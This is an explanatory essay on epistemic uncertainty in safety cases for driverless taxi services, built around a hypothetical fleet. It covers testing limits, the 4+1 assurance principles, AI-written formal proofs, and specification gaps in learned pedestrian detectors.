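# Compounded epistemic uncertainty in safety cases for systems of autonomous components, people, conventional engineering and environments

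## Safety cases and the kinds of uncertainty they contain

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. The organisation that builds or runs the system usually writes it, and a regulator or an independent reviewer decides whether to accept it. Operators of nuclear plants, offshore oil platforms, railways and military aircraft have written safety cases for decades. In April 2026 California adopted rules that require one from makers of driverless cars, and a United Nations forum adopted similar rules two months later.

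Older safety cases deal largely with equipment that engineers built to a written specification. A driverless taxi service has a lot of such equipment, but it also involves software that learned to drive from data, staff who advise the cars from an office, and the public in the city where it operates. One claim is that a safety case for such a mixed system is harder to make, easier to overturn and quicker to expire. Whether that is right depends on what people don't know about the system when they sign the safety case, and on what kind of uncertainty that is.

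### The parts of a safety case

*Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) describes how Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs driverless taxis in several American cities, writes its safety case. The paper takes its definition of a safety case from UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, which requires the argument to be "compelling, comprehensible, and valid". Waymo's top claim is "absence of unreasonable risk", where risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and a risk is unreasonable if society would judge it unacceptable in the context. The safety case can therefore be right even if people get hurt, but it is wrong if they get hurt more often or more severely than it allows for.

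Suppose a smaller company runs 200 driverless taxis in one city. Its top claim (the statement that the whole safety case is meant to establish) might be that the service is acceptably safe for carrying passengers without a driver, inside the ring road, at up to 45 miles an hour, in any weather except snow and thick fog. The limits on area, speed and weather are the operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions under which an autonomous system is meant to work. Regulators write ODDs in much the same terms, such as area, road type and weather.

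Nobody can check the top claim directly, so the company divides it into supporting claims that somebody can check:

- The driving software avoids collisions at least as well as an attentive human driver. The evidence is simulated conflicts and test miles.
- When the software sends a request for help, a person in the office answers quickly and gives sound advice. The evidence is call logs and training records.
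- The brakes, sensors and radio link work to specification, and the car stops safely if one of them fails. The evidence is bench tests and failure rates.
- The taxis meet only the roads, traffic and weather for which the company tested them, and pull over otherwise. The evidence is road surveys and weather records.

The supporting claims depend on assumptions, which the company takes as true without much evidence of its own. For example, it assumes that the mobile network covers the whole area, that the traffic lights have power, and that passengers don't open the doors in moving traffic. The supporting claims and assumptions are the premises of the safety case, and the top claim depends on them.

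A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the step between them. If an assistant has directed a taxi into a closed street, there is reason to doubt the claim about sound advice. Suppose the call logs show an average answer time of ten seconds. If the logs omit dropped calls, the evidence is in doubt. If they are complete but cover only ordinary days, when perhaps three taxis call at once, the step from the logs to the claim that calls are answered quickly when it matters is weak, because sixty taxis may call at once on some evening.

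Writers of safety cases have an incentive not to look for defeaters. Favarò and colleagues acknowledge the concern, which they trace to the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, that a safety case tends to include only supporting evidence. Charles Haddon-Cave, who reviewed the 2006 loss of a British Nimrod military aircraft, made the related complaint that a team that starts from "the aircraft is acceptably safe" can end up assuming it.

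Many engineers draw the whole structure in Goal Structuring Notation, a diagram language from the University of York in which boxes stand for claims, evidence and context, and arrows show what supports what. Waymo writes its claims in tables instead. In both formats, the final step to the top claim is hard to calculate. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists twelve criteria that Waymo reviews before it approves a release, from cybersecurity to predicted collision rates. It says that no single method covers everything and that nobody can yet combine the risks from such different sources into one number, so reviewers compare the results and use their judgment.

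### Where safety cases come from

A safety case requires the developer to explain why a particular system is safe. The alternative is a rulebook, in which the regulator lists the required tests and design features and the manufacturer shows that it complied. A rulebook works well when the regulator knows what to list.

Engineers have often adopted safety cases after a disaster. Favarò and colleagues (2023) cite Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Piper Alpha fire, which killed 167 people on a North Sea oil platform in 1988, and the board under Harold Gehman that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. Cullen recommended that operators of offshore installations submit safety cases to the regulator, and British law soon required them to do so. *Incorporating Epistemic Uncertainty into the Safety Assurance of Socio-Technical Systems* (Leong, Kelly and Alexander, 2017) lists defence,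 aerospace, cars and railways among the industries that have since adopted safety cases.

The legal duty to prepare a safety case is new for driverless cars. Under the rules in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company that wants to deploy ordinary-sized driverless cars must complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one. It must also prepare a structured safety case for the vehicle's hardware, software and operations. The safety case is the argument about what the evidence from those miles shows.

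The UN's rules for fully autonomous driving, the first global ones, date from 24 June 2026. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must demonstrate that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk, run an audited safety management system and keep monitoring performance after deployment. The proposal for a global technical regulation, which GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises, explicitly includes a documented safety case. UN News expected the rules to enter into force in about a month, but The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives the date as January 2027.

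### A driverless taxi service in four parts

Waymo's safety case covers the whole taxi service, of which the driving software is only one part. Favarò and colleagues argue in the 2023 account that a company with a fleet on the road can make a thorough assessment only at the level of the service, which includes dispatch, rider support, roadside help and remote assistance. California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) puts Waymo at more than a million passenger trips a month in California by September 2025.

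The imaginary company's service has the same ingredients, and they fall into four parts.

The driving software is the autonomous component, a part that makes decisions a person would otherwise make. Such components now usually use machine learning. Engineers class a system like Waymo's as Level 4, meaning that within its ODD it does all the driving and handles its own failures without a human ready to take over.

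The people are the remote assistants, the passengers and everyone else on the road. A remote assistant advises a driverless vehicle from elsewhere but does not steer it. Waymo's assistants supply information and direction, while the software steers and brakes. In remote driving, the distant person has the controls. California's new rules set permit and training requirements for both remote assistance and remote driving.

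Conventional engineering means hardware and software built to a written specification that engineers can check them against. In the taxi, this includes the brakes, the radio link and the sensor hardware.

The environment is everything else, including streets, weather, traffic signals, the mobile network, roadworks and parades. The ODD is the company's attempt to define the part of the environment that the taxis can handle.

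The boundaries between these categories are not sharp. A laser sensor is conventional engineering, but the neural network that detects pedestrians in its data is not. The radio can meet its specification and still lose the signal between tall buildings. Waymo sorts hazards differently, into architectural ones (base vehicle, sensors, computing), behavioural ones (the driving) and operational ones (riders, remote assistance, maintenance). Still, some division of this kind is hard to avoid. Richard Hawkins, an engineer who worked on the University of York's guidance on autonomous systems, says in Lloyd's Register Foundation's *AAIP launch new guidance on the safety of autonomous systems* that the assurance process must consider the system, its environment and the interactions between the actors in it.

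Fleet size matters as well. In the 2025 paper, Favarò and colleagues include the number of cars in the context of a release, along with the vehicle, the ODD and the locations. Twenty taxis and two thousand taxis can run identical software on identical streets, but the office that answers their calls has far more to handle with the larger fleet.

### Chance and ignorance

Two separate things prevent an onlooker from predicting the next toss of a coin whose bias nobody knows. The first is that tosses vary by chance, and would still vary if the onlooker knew the bias exactly. This is aleatory uncertainty, from the Latin for dice. The second is that the onlooker doesn't know the bias. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge and which more information could in principle reduce. Here, the onlooker could easily get that information by watching more tosses.

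Suppose that at the start every bias, from never heads to always heads, seems equally likely. After *n* tosses, ignorance of the bias accounts for exactly 1/(*n* + 3) of the variance (the usual measure of spread) in the next toss, and chance accounts for the rest. The share due to ignorance is a third before the first toss and about 1% after a hundred, but the variance due to chance remains even after a million.

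For a single toss, the kind of uncertainty hardly matters, because a fair coin and the coin of unknown bias both give even odds of heads. Over ten tosses, the probability that a fair coin lands heads every time is 1 in 1,024. For the unknown coin it is 1 in 11, because the coin may be one that nearly always lands heads. Taxis that all run the same software are more like repeated tosses of one coin than tosses of many different coins, because if the software has a weakness that nobody has found, every car in the fleet has it.

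What counts as chance also depends on the model. In *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*, Gansch and Adee use two planets as an example. An astronomer with Newton's laws can calculate where each planet will be next year, while one who only tallies past sightings can give only probabilities. So when engineers call aleatory uncertainty irreducible, they mean that it can't be reduced under a given choice of model.

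### Known gaps and unknown gaps

The coin arithmetic assumes one coin with a fixed bias. If somebody swaps the coin at toss 500, the formula still produces high-confidence estimates for a coin that is no longer in use. In a similar example from Gansch and Adee, the two planets start to move in ways that neither astronomer can explain, because there is a third planet. Gansch and Adee call such unrecognized gaps in knowledge ontological uncertainty and use "epistemic" only for gaps that people are aware of. Leong and colleagues call both kinds epistemic and divide them into known and unknown. The wider usage is more convenient for safety cases because both kinds are a lack of knowledge, and an unknown gap can become a known one when somebody thinks of it.

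For the taxi company, a known gap might be that nobody has tested the software in hail. An unknown gap is not recorded anywhere, so examples can be given only in hindsight.

Gaps in a safety case can go unresolved even when the team knows about them. Leong and colleagues open with an invented but plausible meeting before a flight trial. An operator asks whether a piece of equipment can work in the planned flight profile, but the specification is missing. The project managers have had this gap on record since the design phase and never followed it up. A junior engineer wonders whether the pilot will have too many things to do at once, but isn't sure that it matters and keeps quiet, so this doubt is never recorded. Leong and colleagues explain that teams have little time, so they drop doubts that look unimportant, though these may become important later, when the system has to work with other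 systems. Developers also often write the safety case near the end of the project, when the design is expensive to change.

Their remedy is a checklist of accident causes, which they collected from more than thirty topics in the safety literature and sorted under six headings: human, organisation, technology, process, information and environment. They then compared the headings with ten of the standard diagrams that the British Ministry of Defence uses to describe military systems. No diagram fully covered all six. Eight left out the environment and two covered it in part, while three left out human factors and seven covered them in part. An analyst who looks for hazards in one of these diagrams will tend to miss those that arise from what the diagram leaves out.

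They also reviewed a textbook hazard analysis of an aircraft braking on a runway and identified three more causal paths: a distracted pilot, a wet runway that keeps the automatic brake from sensing touchdown, and ground crews whose emergency training no one could confirm. They would add the first two directly to the hazard analysis and keep the third on file as plausible but uncertain until someone found out about the training.

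This evidence is modest. The aircraft is fictitious, and the people who wrote the checklist also applied it. The textbook analysis already listed wet and icy runways among its conditions, so in that instance the exercise added a mechanism rather than a new hazard. The exercise does make it believable that a competent analysis can miss whole classes of cause, but Leong and colleagues did not measure how often such omissions lead to accidents.

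### Doubt about the argument itself

Assurance uncertainty concerns the safety argument rather than the system. It is a lack of knowledge about whether the argument is complete and valid. For example, the taxi company's safety case could fail even if every document in its file were accurate, because nobody thought to include the depot mechanics who realign the sensors after a repair.

The University of York's *Managing assurance deficits* defines an assurance deficit as a gap in information or knowledge about the system and its behaviour. It accepts that some deficits will always remain, since nobody has complete knowledge of a system and its surroundings. The guidance offers four responses, all of which depend on somebody having noticed the deficit. If the company does not know how its software reacts to a police officer directing traffic by hand, it can change the design so that the car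 stops and calls an assistant, restrict the operation by keeping taxis away from the stadium on match days, stage tests to fill the gap, or accept the risk. If it restricts the operation, it may later learn enough from experience to relax the restriction.

In machine learning, "epistemic uncertainty" often means a model's estimate of its own ignorance about a particular output, which is much narrower than the epistemic uncertainty in a safety case. One common way to get such an estimate is to train several networks on the same data and measure how much they disagree about, say, whether the shape ahead is a cyclist. A taxi that slows down when they disagree is probably safer, but the estimate covers only that one component, not tired remote assistants or worn brakes. It also needs its own evidence, since networks trained on the same data can agree on a wrong answer. Gansch and Adee list components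 that estimate their own uncertainty among the ways to tolerate uncertainty, along with sensors that have overlapping fields of view, but they think such methods can do little about things that the developers' models leave out altogether.

### The claim in four premises

The claim about mixed systems has four premises of its own. Throughout, the comparison is with a system that consists only of conventional engineering.

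1. Autonomous components, people and open environments carry uncertainty that the usual methods cannot settle before deployment. In other words, much of it is not resolvable: no feasible investigation would settle it before the result was out of date.
2. These uncertainties compound. Together they create more doubt about the whole than separate treatment of the parts shows.
3. The safety case is therefore less robust, meaning that the top claim, or a useful weaker one, is less likely to survive the discovery that a premise is false.
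4. The safety case is also less durable, meaning that it stays valid for a shorter time as the system, its people and its environment change.

Someone can accept the first premise and reject the second. A great deal may be unknown about both the software and the remote assistants, but the two may have so little to do with each other that a separate safety margin for each is enough. Someone can also accept the first two premises and doubt the "therefore" in the third, arguing that a company that expects to be wrong can write a safety case with that in mind.

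Robustness and durability are easy to confuse. Robustness is how much of a safety case still holds if part of it was wrong from the start, for example because the remote assistants were never as fast as the logs suggested. Durability is how long a correct safety case stays correct. If the assistants were fast enough only until the company doubled its fleet, the case was correct only until then. California's rules already cover some changes of this kind. According to Covington's *California's new AV rules open door to heavy duty deployment* (2026), a manufacturer needs a permit modification for any of seven specified changes, such as a change to the level of automation or to the days of the week on which the cars run, and each modification brings further safety-case requirements.

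## Why doubts about deterministic engineered systems are easier to settle

The first premise depends on the difference between resolvable uncertainty, which a feasible investigation could settle in time, and uncertainty that no such investigation could settle. Suppose the taxi company wants to know whether a new brake pad stops the car quickly enough on a wet road. An engineer can find out on a test track within a week, and the answer holds for as long as the company buys the same pad. The company may also want to know how often pedestrians step out in front of a driverless car. It could station observers on street corners for two years, but by then people will have got used to the cars, and the result will describe how they behaved when the cars were new.

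Questions like the one about the brake pad are common in conventional engineering because of four properties:

- The specification is complete. Somebody has written down what the part must do in every condition it will meet, so any result is either right or wrong.
- The behaviour decomposes into parts. Engineers can work out what the whole will do from what each part does and how the parts connect.
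- Tests are repeatable. The same input gives the same result or, for hardware that wears, the same spread of results.
- Conditions stay the same. In service, the part meets the conditions in which engineers tested it.

Real equipment has these properties only to a degree.

### The 4+1 principles and a brake controller

*The Principles of Software Safety Assurance*, by Hawkins, Habli and Kelly, identifies four principles, often implicit, that the main software safety standards for aircraft, cars and industrial equipment have in common, plus one that cuts across them. Together they are called the 4+1 model. The taxi's anti-lock brake controller, a small computer that briefly releases the brake on any wheel about to lock, is a convenient example.

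Principle 1 is that the software's safety requirements must address its contribution to hazards in the whole system. The hazard here is a moving car that can't brake, and the controller could contribute by releasing a brake for too long. A usable requirement would limit each release to, say, a fifth of a second. Hawkins and colleagues warn that a vaguer requirement, such as "the software should be correct", can miss the failures that hurt people. Some hospital infusion pumps read one key press as several, so a nurse who entered 10 millilitres an hour could get 100. This principle needs a complete specification, because nobody checks for a hazard that no requirement covers.

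Principle 2 is that requirements must keep their intent as engineers break them down into more detailed ones. On an Airbus A320 that landed in heavy rain at Warsaw in 1993, the spoilers and reverse thrust, which slow the aircraft, were required to work only on the ground. The software treated the aircraft as on the ground if each main landing gear carried more than 12 tons or, for the spoilers only, if the wheels were turning faster than 72 knots. The pilots had banked the aircraft for a crosswind that turned out to be a tailwind, so it touched down on one side, and the wheel on that side slid over the water without spinning up. Neither condition held, the pilots had no override, and two people died, although the software had met its detailed requirements. A brake controller has the same weakness if a designer translates "the car has stopped" into "the wheels have stopped", which can be true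 on ice while the car is still moving. Engineers rely on this decomposition, so the detailed requirements must together preserve the intent of the original one in every condition the car will meet.

Principle 3 is that the software must satisfy its requirements. The brake team can feed recorded wheel speeds into the controller and compare each response with the fifth-of-a-second limit. If a response is too slow, they can replay the same recording to find the cause and confirm the repair. This requires repeatable tests. The tests must also include difficult inputs. Hawkins and colleagues cite NASA's Mars Polar Lander, which probably crashed because its software shut down the descent engines early. Its testers had not adequately tested the effect of brief false signals from the touchdown sensors.

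Principle 4 requires engineers to identify and mitigate hazardous behaviour that the requirements don't cover and that arises from the design or from mistakes in building it. In 2005 a Boeing 777 flying out of Perth began to give false alerts, and its autopilot behaved dangerously. One of its accelerometers had failed about four years earlier, and the software had correctly switched to a backup. When the backup failed too, the software went back to the first one, because a restart had erased the record that it was faulty. The brake team should therefore ask whether their controller loses its record of a broken wheel sensor when the car is switched off overnight. They can ask such questions about one component at a time because the system's behaviour can be broken down into the behaviour of its components. Even so, Hawkins and colleagues find that the standards discuss this kind of analysis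 least.

Principle 4+1 is that confidence in the other four should be in proportion to the software's contribution to risk. The Sizewell B nuclear power station has a computerised protection system and a separate hard-wired one. Because the two fail in sufficiently independent ways, the regulator could accept less evidence about the software. The Boeing 777's main flight computer has no such fallback, so Boeing gave it triple redundancy and extensive verification, including mathematical proofs. For the taxi's brakes, the evidence needed depends on how often the anti-lock function cuts in and what happens if it fails. Estimates of both assume conditions stay the same. If the company moves the fleet to a city with icy winters, the old estimates are too low.

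### What testing can show

Whether the system is a brake, a neural network or a person, showing by testing that it rarely fails takes many trials. If a system fails with probability *p* on each independent trial, it passes *n* trials in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below *p*, the tester needs enough trials that a system with a failure rate of *p* would pass them all at most one time in twenty. This takes about 3/*p* trials, since the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. Showing that the rate is below one in a thousand therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure.

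A test bench that applies a brake once a second completes 3 million applications in only 35 days, which is enough to show a failure rate below one in a million. Engineers can use these trials as evidence of how the brake will perform on the road because the bench reproduces the forces and temperatures that affect a brake.

For a whole driverless car, the trials are kilometres driven in traffic. One figure for human drivers in Germany is one collision per 3.85 million kilometres. To show that its taxis do better, the company needs about 11.5 million kilometres without a collision of any kind and with no change to the software. If each of its 200 taxis covers 300 kilometres a day, that takes a little over six months. Even a fleet twice as safe as human drivers has only a 22% chance of covering that distance without a collision. After a single collision, the required distance rises to about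 18 million kilometres.

Rarer failures are much harder to rule out by testing. American aviation guidance mentions a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour for failures that would bring down an aircraft. By the same rule, demonstrating that probability would take 3 billion hours of flying, or more than 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reach the same conclusion by a different argument in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. They consider a tester who starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for *t*₀ hours without a failure. Under their model of ignorance, the tester should believe that the program has a *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*) chance of surviving another *t* hours. After a thousand failure-free hours, that is an even chance of surviving another thousand and about one chance in a thousand of surviving the next million.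 A tester who is confident that the program will survive the next million hours after so short a test must therefore have been confident in it before the test began.

Fixing the faults found in testing doesn't solve the problem. In data that Littlewood and Strigini analyse from a command and control system, total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the estimated time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. The common faults show up first, leaving the rare ones. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. Each repair may also introduce a new fault.

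Computers are far cheaper now, so engineers can simulate far more trials. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, concede this but still think their basic message holds. They point out that with enough simulated trials, the main doubt becomes whether the simulator is faithful and whether the program that checks the results is correct. They also say they never set a fixed limit of one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands, although some readers thought they had. The reliability that anyone can demonstrate depends on the system and the available evidence.

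### Evidence from design

Airliners nevertheless have an excellent safety record, so something other than testing must justify confidence in them. In conventional engineering, much of this confidence comes from design. A bridge that holds twice the heaviest expected load will hold the expected load, because steel behaves continuously, and a little less stress never makes it fail. Engineers also keep designs simple and change little from one generation to the next.

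Software benefits less from these methods. A program can handle two inputs correctly and fail on one that lies between them, so no software test is equivalent to the double load. A good track record helps only modestly. If a development method has succeeded ten times out of ten, and nothing else is known about it, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a probability of 11/12 that the next attempt will succeed. Independent teams can write several versions of a program so that a failure in one can be corrected by the others, but experiments show that the versions fail together more often than chance would suggest, since an input that is hard for one team tends to be hard for the others. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that nobody could yet validate extreme reliability in complex software. Their argument is about conventional software, so the first premise can't rely on this limit being specific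 to machine learning.

Rushby (2017), in *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, offers an explanation of why aircraft certification has nevertheless worked. Evidence from design can support a claim that testing alone can't, namely that the system contains no relevant fault at all. Suppose the reviewers give that claim a probability *q*, and suppose a faulty system would fail on each flight with probability *p*. The chance of *n* flights without a failure is then

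*q* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*)^*n*.

The second term shrinks towards zero as the number of flights grows, but the first doesn't depend on *n*. If *q* is 0.9, the chance of a whole service life without a catastrophic software failure is at least 0.9, however long that life is. Flight tests only have to address the remaining doubt for the first six months or so, while the fleet is small. Experience from those months then supports confidence in the next six, when the fleet is larger, and if a fault appears, regulators order a repair.

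This is a plausible account of past success, as Rushby says, but no more than that. The 0.9 is a reviewer's judgment, and at that value Rushby expects one of ten aircraft types to have a fault. Still, the formula helps show how the brake controller differs from a learned pedestrian detector. We can meaningfully ask whether the controller is free of faults, because it either meets its written requirements or doesn't. Every pedestrian detector misses some pedestrians, so its *q* is practically zero and only the shrinking term is left.

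### Two disasters with conventional equipment

Engineers do not always know their conventional systems well, as the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant show. Two 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. Ordinary flight-control software called MCAS pushed the nose down whenever a sensor indicated that the wing was at too steep an angle to the airflow. It used one sensor at a time, and on both flights that sensor was wrong. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and counteract it within seconds. At Fukushima, the sea defences were designed for a tsunami of about 6 metres. The tsunami that struck in 2011 was about 14 metres high. It flooded the backup generators, and three reactors melted down.

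These cases show serious epistemic uncertainty, but much of it could have been resolved. Boeing could have put ordinary crews in a simulator, failed the sensor without warning and timed their reactions. After the crashes, engineers found the cause and changed the software so that it compares two sensors. American regulators let the aircraft fly again after about 20 months. At Fukushima, the operator's engineers calculated in 2008 that a wave of more than 15 metres was possible, and management asked for further study. Doubts about conventional engineering are easier to settle, but the organisation must still be willing to settle them.

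This defence relies partly on hindsight, since after an accident it's easy to name a study that would have prevented it. It's also less convincing for Fukushima than for Boeing. The 2008 calculation estimated the height of a possible tsunami, but tsunamis that large occur centuries apart, so no feasible study could have estimated their frequency with much precision.

A second possible defence, that the conventional engineering itself was sound because the mistaken assumptions concerned pilots and the sea, is too broad. People operate every conventional system somewhere, and if each failure counts against the people or the surroundings, none can count against the engineering. The Boeing 777's software fault was in the conventional engineering and went undiscovered for years. So a system that consists only of conventional engineering is an idealisation, and the comparison in the first premise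 is one of degree. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026) make a similar concession in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, a report from a workshop of specialists in verification and robotics. They say that many of the problems they discuss also affect conventional systems, but are more pressing when a system makes decisions with little human oversight.

### A frozen network is deterministic too

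Determinism can't explain why doubts about conventional engineered systems are easier to settle, though engineers often describe the difference in those terms, and neither can repeatable testing. Once developers freeze a trained neural network, it is a fixed calculation. Apart from tiny rounding differences on some chips, it gives the same answer for the same image every time. Engineers can replay a recorded drive through it as often as they like, so it allows repeatable tests as well as a brake controller does. Brake pads are less deterministic, because they vary from batch to batch and wear unevenly, yet doubts about them are much easier to settle.

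Autonomy alone doesn't explain the difference either. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) points out that London's Docklands Light Railway has long run trains without human control, and that such railways have good safety records. Physical barriers keep people away from the tracks, and a signalling system controls the traffic. Driverless cars, by contrast, work in complex and changing surroundings, and their developers can only partly define the cars' goals. When developers use machine learning, they provide examples instead of defining the task directly.

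Of the four properties, the complete specification accounts for most of the contrast, because the others are much less useful without it. A repeatable test of a pedestrian detector gives the same answer every time, but a person has to say what is in the picture before anyone can tell whether the answer is right, and nobody has a rule that covers every future picture. Engineers can divide a network into layers, but they can't check the layers one by one because no document specifies what each layer should do. Stable conditions help make a complete specification possible. The railway's fences, for example, keep the list of things a train might meet short enough to write down.

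Rushby divides assurance into four claims: the requirements match what the customer wants, the assumptions describe the world correctly, the specification satisfies the requirements, and the finished system satisfies the specification. Analysis can in principle settle the last two, because they compare one document or program with another. The first two compare a document with the world, and this is where the A320, the 737 MAX and Fukushima went wrong. Conventional engineering therefore has its main advantage on the last two claims. It has a smaller advantage on the first two because its equipment is given narrower jobs.

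### Cheaper proofs

In 2026 the last of these claims became much easier to settle for some software. Formal verification is mathematical proof that a program has a stated property for every input, including untested ones. It used to take so much work that few projects attempted it. The proof for seL4, a small operating system kernel, took about 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company and its partner Theorem had the AI model Claude write proofs for 123 open-source libraries in a few weeks.

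Fuzz tests feed a library random inputs to try to make it crash. If the library passes a million such inputs, the 3/*p* rule shows only that fewer than about three in a million similar inputs cause a crash. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that Claude instead proved, for 239 fuzz-test programs, that no input under 64 megabytes causes a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. In some cases it first had to repair bugs it found.

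Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that a human reviewer can accept a language model's proof without trusting the model. The model may write nonsense, but a small, verified program checks every step and rejects an invalid proof, so the model has to try again. The reviewer needs to trust only the checker and the statement that was proved.

The remaining doubt is about that statement. The 239 proofs cover single-threaded programs running on a mathematical model of one kind of processor and of Linux. They don't rule out other bugs in the libraries, and a program that never crashes can still give wrong answers. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, say in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that as proofs get easier to produce, the main difficulty moves to the specification, the model and the choice of assumptions. Keles, who is optimistic about the technique, adds in *Formal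 Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026) that people mean many different things by "formally verified" and that systems with that label still have bugs. It is unclear how often they do. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody collected figures on how often a "proved" property turned out to be false.

A project on CPython, the program that runs nearly all Python code, illustrates the difficulty. Python has no precise written definition, so in practice the language is whatever CPython does. Andrews and Zhang (2026), in *Formalizing CPython*, had AI agents copy its functions line by line into Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. By November the agents had finished 4,071 functions, about 16% of the total, and the work had produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of them about crashes or corrupted memory. But the proofs are about the copies. To show that a copy matches the original,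 the agents ran both on tens of thousands of inputs, so the 3/*p* rule applies again. If 30,000 inputs give matching results, the copy may still differ from the original on one input in 10,000.

For the taxi company, a proof could now establish at modest cost that the brake controller's code never releases a brake for more than a fifth of a second. It wouldn't show that the wheel sensor reports the right speed on ice, or that the chip runs the code as modelled. The lower cost also makes it easier to repeat a proof within weeks of a software change, so the team has an answer while it's still current, which is the other half of resolvability. The pedestrian detector gains much less, because nobody can state the full property to prove. Progress on the conventional side is therefore widening the gap between the two kinds of component.

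### Grading how hard a system is to assure

The difference is one of degree, so a scale would be useful. *INSYTE* (Porter, Calinescu and colleagues, 2025) classifies systems, from traditional rule-based software to AI agents, on eight dimensions. The University of York lists these as underspecification, adaptiveness, breadth of functionality, depth of functionality, environmental diversity, environmental dynamism, intervention independence and oversight independence. Together they form a profile on a spider-web diagram, which engineers, managers and regulators can all use to discuss the same system.

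A brake controller would score low on underspecification, adaptiveness and breadth. It would score high on intervention independence, because it acts within milliseconds and nobody steps in, but it is still easy to assure. The taxi's driving software would score high on underspecification and on both environmental dimensions, though a frozen version would score low on adaptiveness. Turning these profiles into a grade for difficulty therefore requires weighting the dimensions, and underspecification deserves the most weight.

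A 2024 technical report by the International Electrotechnical Commission gives a coarser scale, which Barker, Groom and Hussain (2025) apply to ships in *A Functional Safety Approach to Support Maritime Autonomy*. Existing safety standards are enough for systems in Class 1. Systems in Class 2 need additional methods, which engineers can identify. For those in Class 3, no known method reduces the risk to an acceptable level. Barker and colleagues put a ship's camera-based object detector in Class 2 if it doesn't learn during the voyage and radar backs it up. A controller that keeps learning at sea would typically be in Class 3, and they advise against using one alone for anything that affects safety. Its designers can bring it into a lower class by restricting where it operates and what it can learn there, by having a simpler system check its decisions, or by adding a safe fallback.

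The safety consultants Barker and colleagues also say that traditional assurance either assumes deterministic, repeatable systems or relies heavily on human operators to reduce risk. They take this from an earlier paper by another consultancy and give no figures for it. The point about determinism applies more to the controller that keeps learning than to a frozen network. The point about operators is more of a problem for conventional engineering, because some of its good record may be due to the people who step in when it fails. The Boeing 777 out of Perth landed safely because a pilot switched off the autopilot and overrode the false warnings. A driverless taxi has nobody on board to do that, and its remote assistant can't drive it.

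## What remains uncertain about the autonomous component

The brake controller's engineers can specify that no release may last longer than a fifth of a second. The engineers responsible for pedestrian detection can't write a complete description of what a pedestrian looks like. It would have to include a man on crutches and a child in a dinosaur costume, exclude a mannequin in a shop window, and account for a passenger leaning out of a parked van, who may become a pedestrian a second later. So in place of a specification, they collect a huge number of pictures, pay people to mark the pedestrians in them, and let a training program adjust the network until its answers mostly match the marks.

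### The semantic gap

*Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (Burton and Herd, 2023) uses the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what designers intend and what they manage to specify. The gap arises when the intentions are implicit and more varied than the written requirements. The paper gives three causes: the environment is complex, the system interacts with people and other machines in unpredictable ways, and the machine takes over decisions from a person. The last cause is easy to overlook because human drivers know without being told that a child may follow a ball into the road. When software makes the decision, somebody has to put this knowledge into a requirement or make sure that the training images convey it.

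*Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) distinguishes problems caused by the difficulty of the task from those caused by the technique. The semantic gap comes from the task, so a pedestrian detector that engineers programmed by hand would have it too, and would probably also find fewer pedestrians. Neural networks add problems of their own. For example, changing a single pixel can sometimes change a network's answer. Better networks can reduce such problems, but the assessor still has only an incomplete standard for judging the networks.

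### Specification and performance insufficiencies

The older car safety standard, ISO 26262, covers faults, such as a broken sensor or a software bug. ISO 21448, "Safety of the intended functionality", covers hazards that arise without a fault. It attributes them to specification insufficiencies, which are gaps or mistakes in the definition of safe behaviour, and performance insufficiencies, which are failures to achieve what the specification requires. Either can stay hidden until a triggering condition, such as a low sun or a person in an unusual posture, leads to dangerous behaviour.

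Suppose the taxi company's requirement covers people who stand, walk or run. Nobody thought of people who sit on the kerb, so the training pictures contain hardly any, and the taxi doesn't slow down for a man sitting with his feet in the road. The gap in the requirement is a specification insufficiency. Burton and Herd also count gaps in the training data as specification insufficiencies, because the data are an implicit specification. If the requirement does cover people in dark clothes at night but the network still misses one in fifty of them, that is a performance insufficiency.

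Testing is much better at exposing performance insufficiencies than insufficiencies of specification. With enough pictures taken at night, a tester can count how many people the detector misses. But someone who forgot to include seated people in the training pictures will probably leave them out of the test pictures too, so the detector can get a perfect score and still miss a man sitting on the kerb. ISO PAS 8800, a newer document on AI in road vehicles, builds on the same scheme.

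Burton and Herd write the requirement on a learned component as a contract under which the output must meet the guarantees for every input that meets the assumptions. No pedestrian detector can do this, so they relax the contract to require only that the probability of breaking a guarantee stay below an agreed limit. A detector can meet this weaker requirement, but the probability depends on how often each kind of input occurs in service, which nobody knows exactly.

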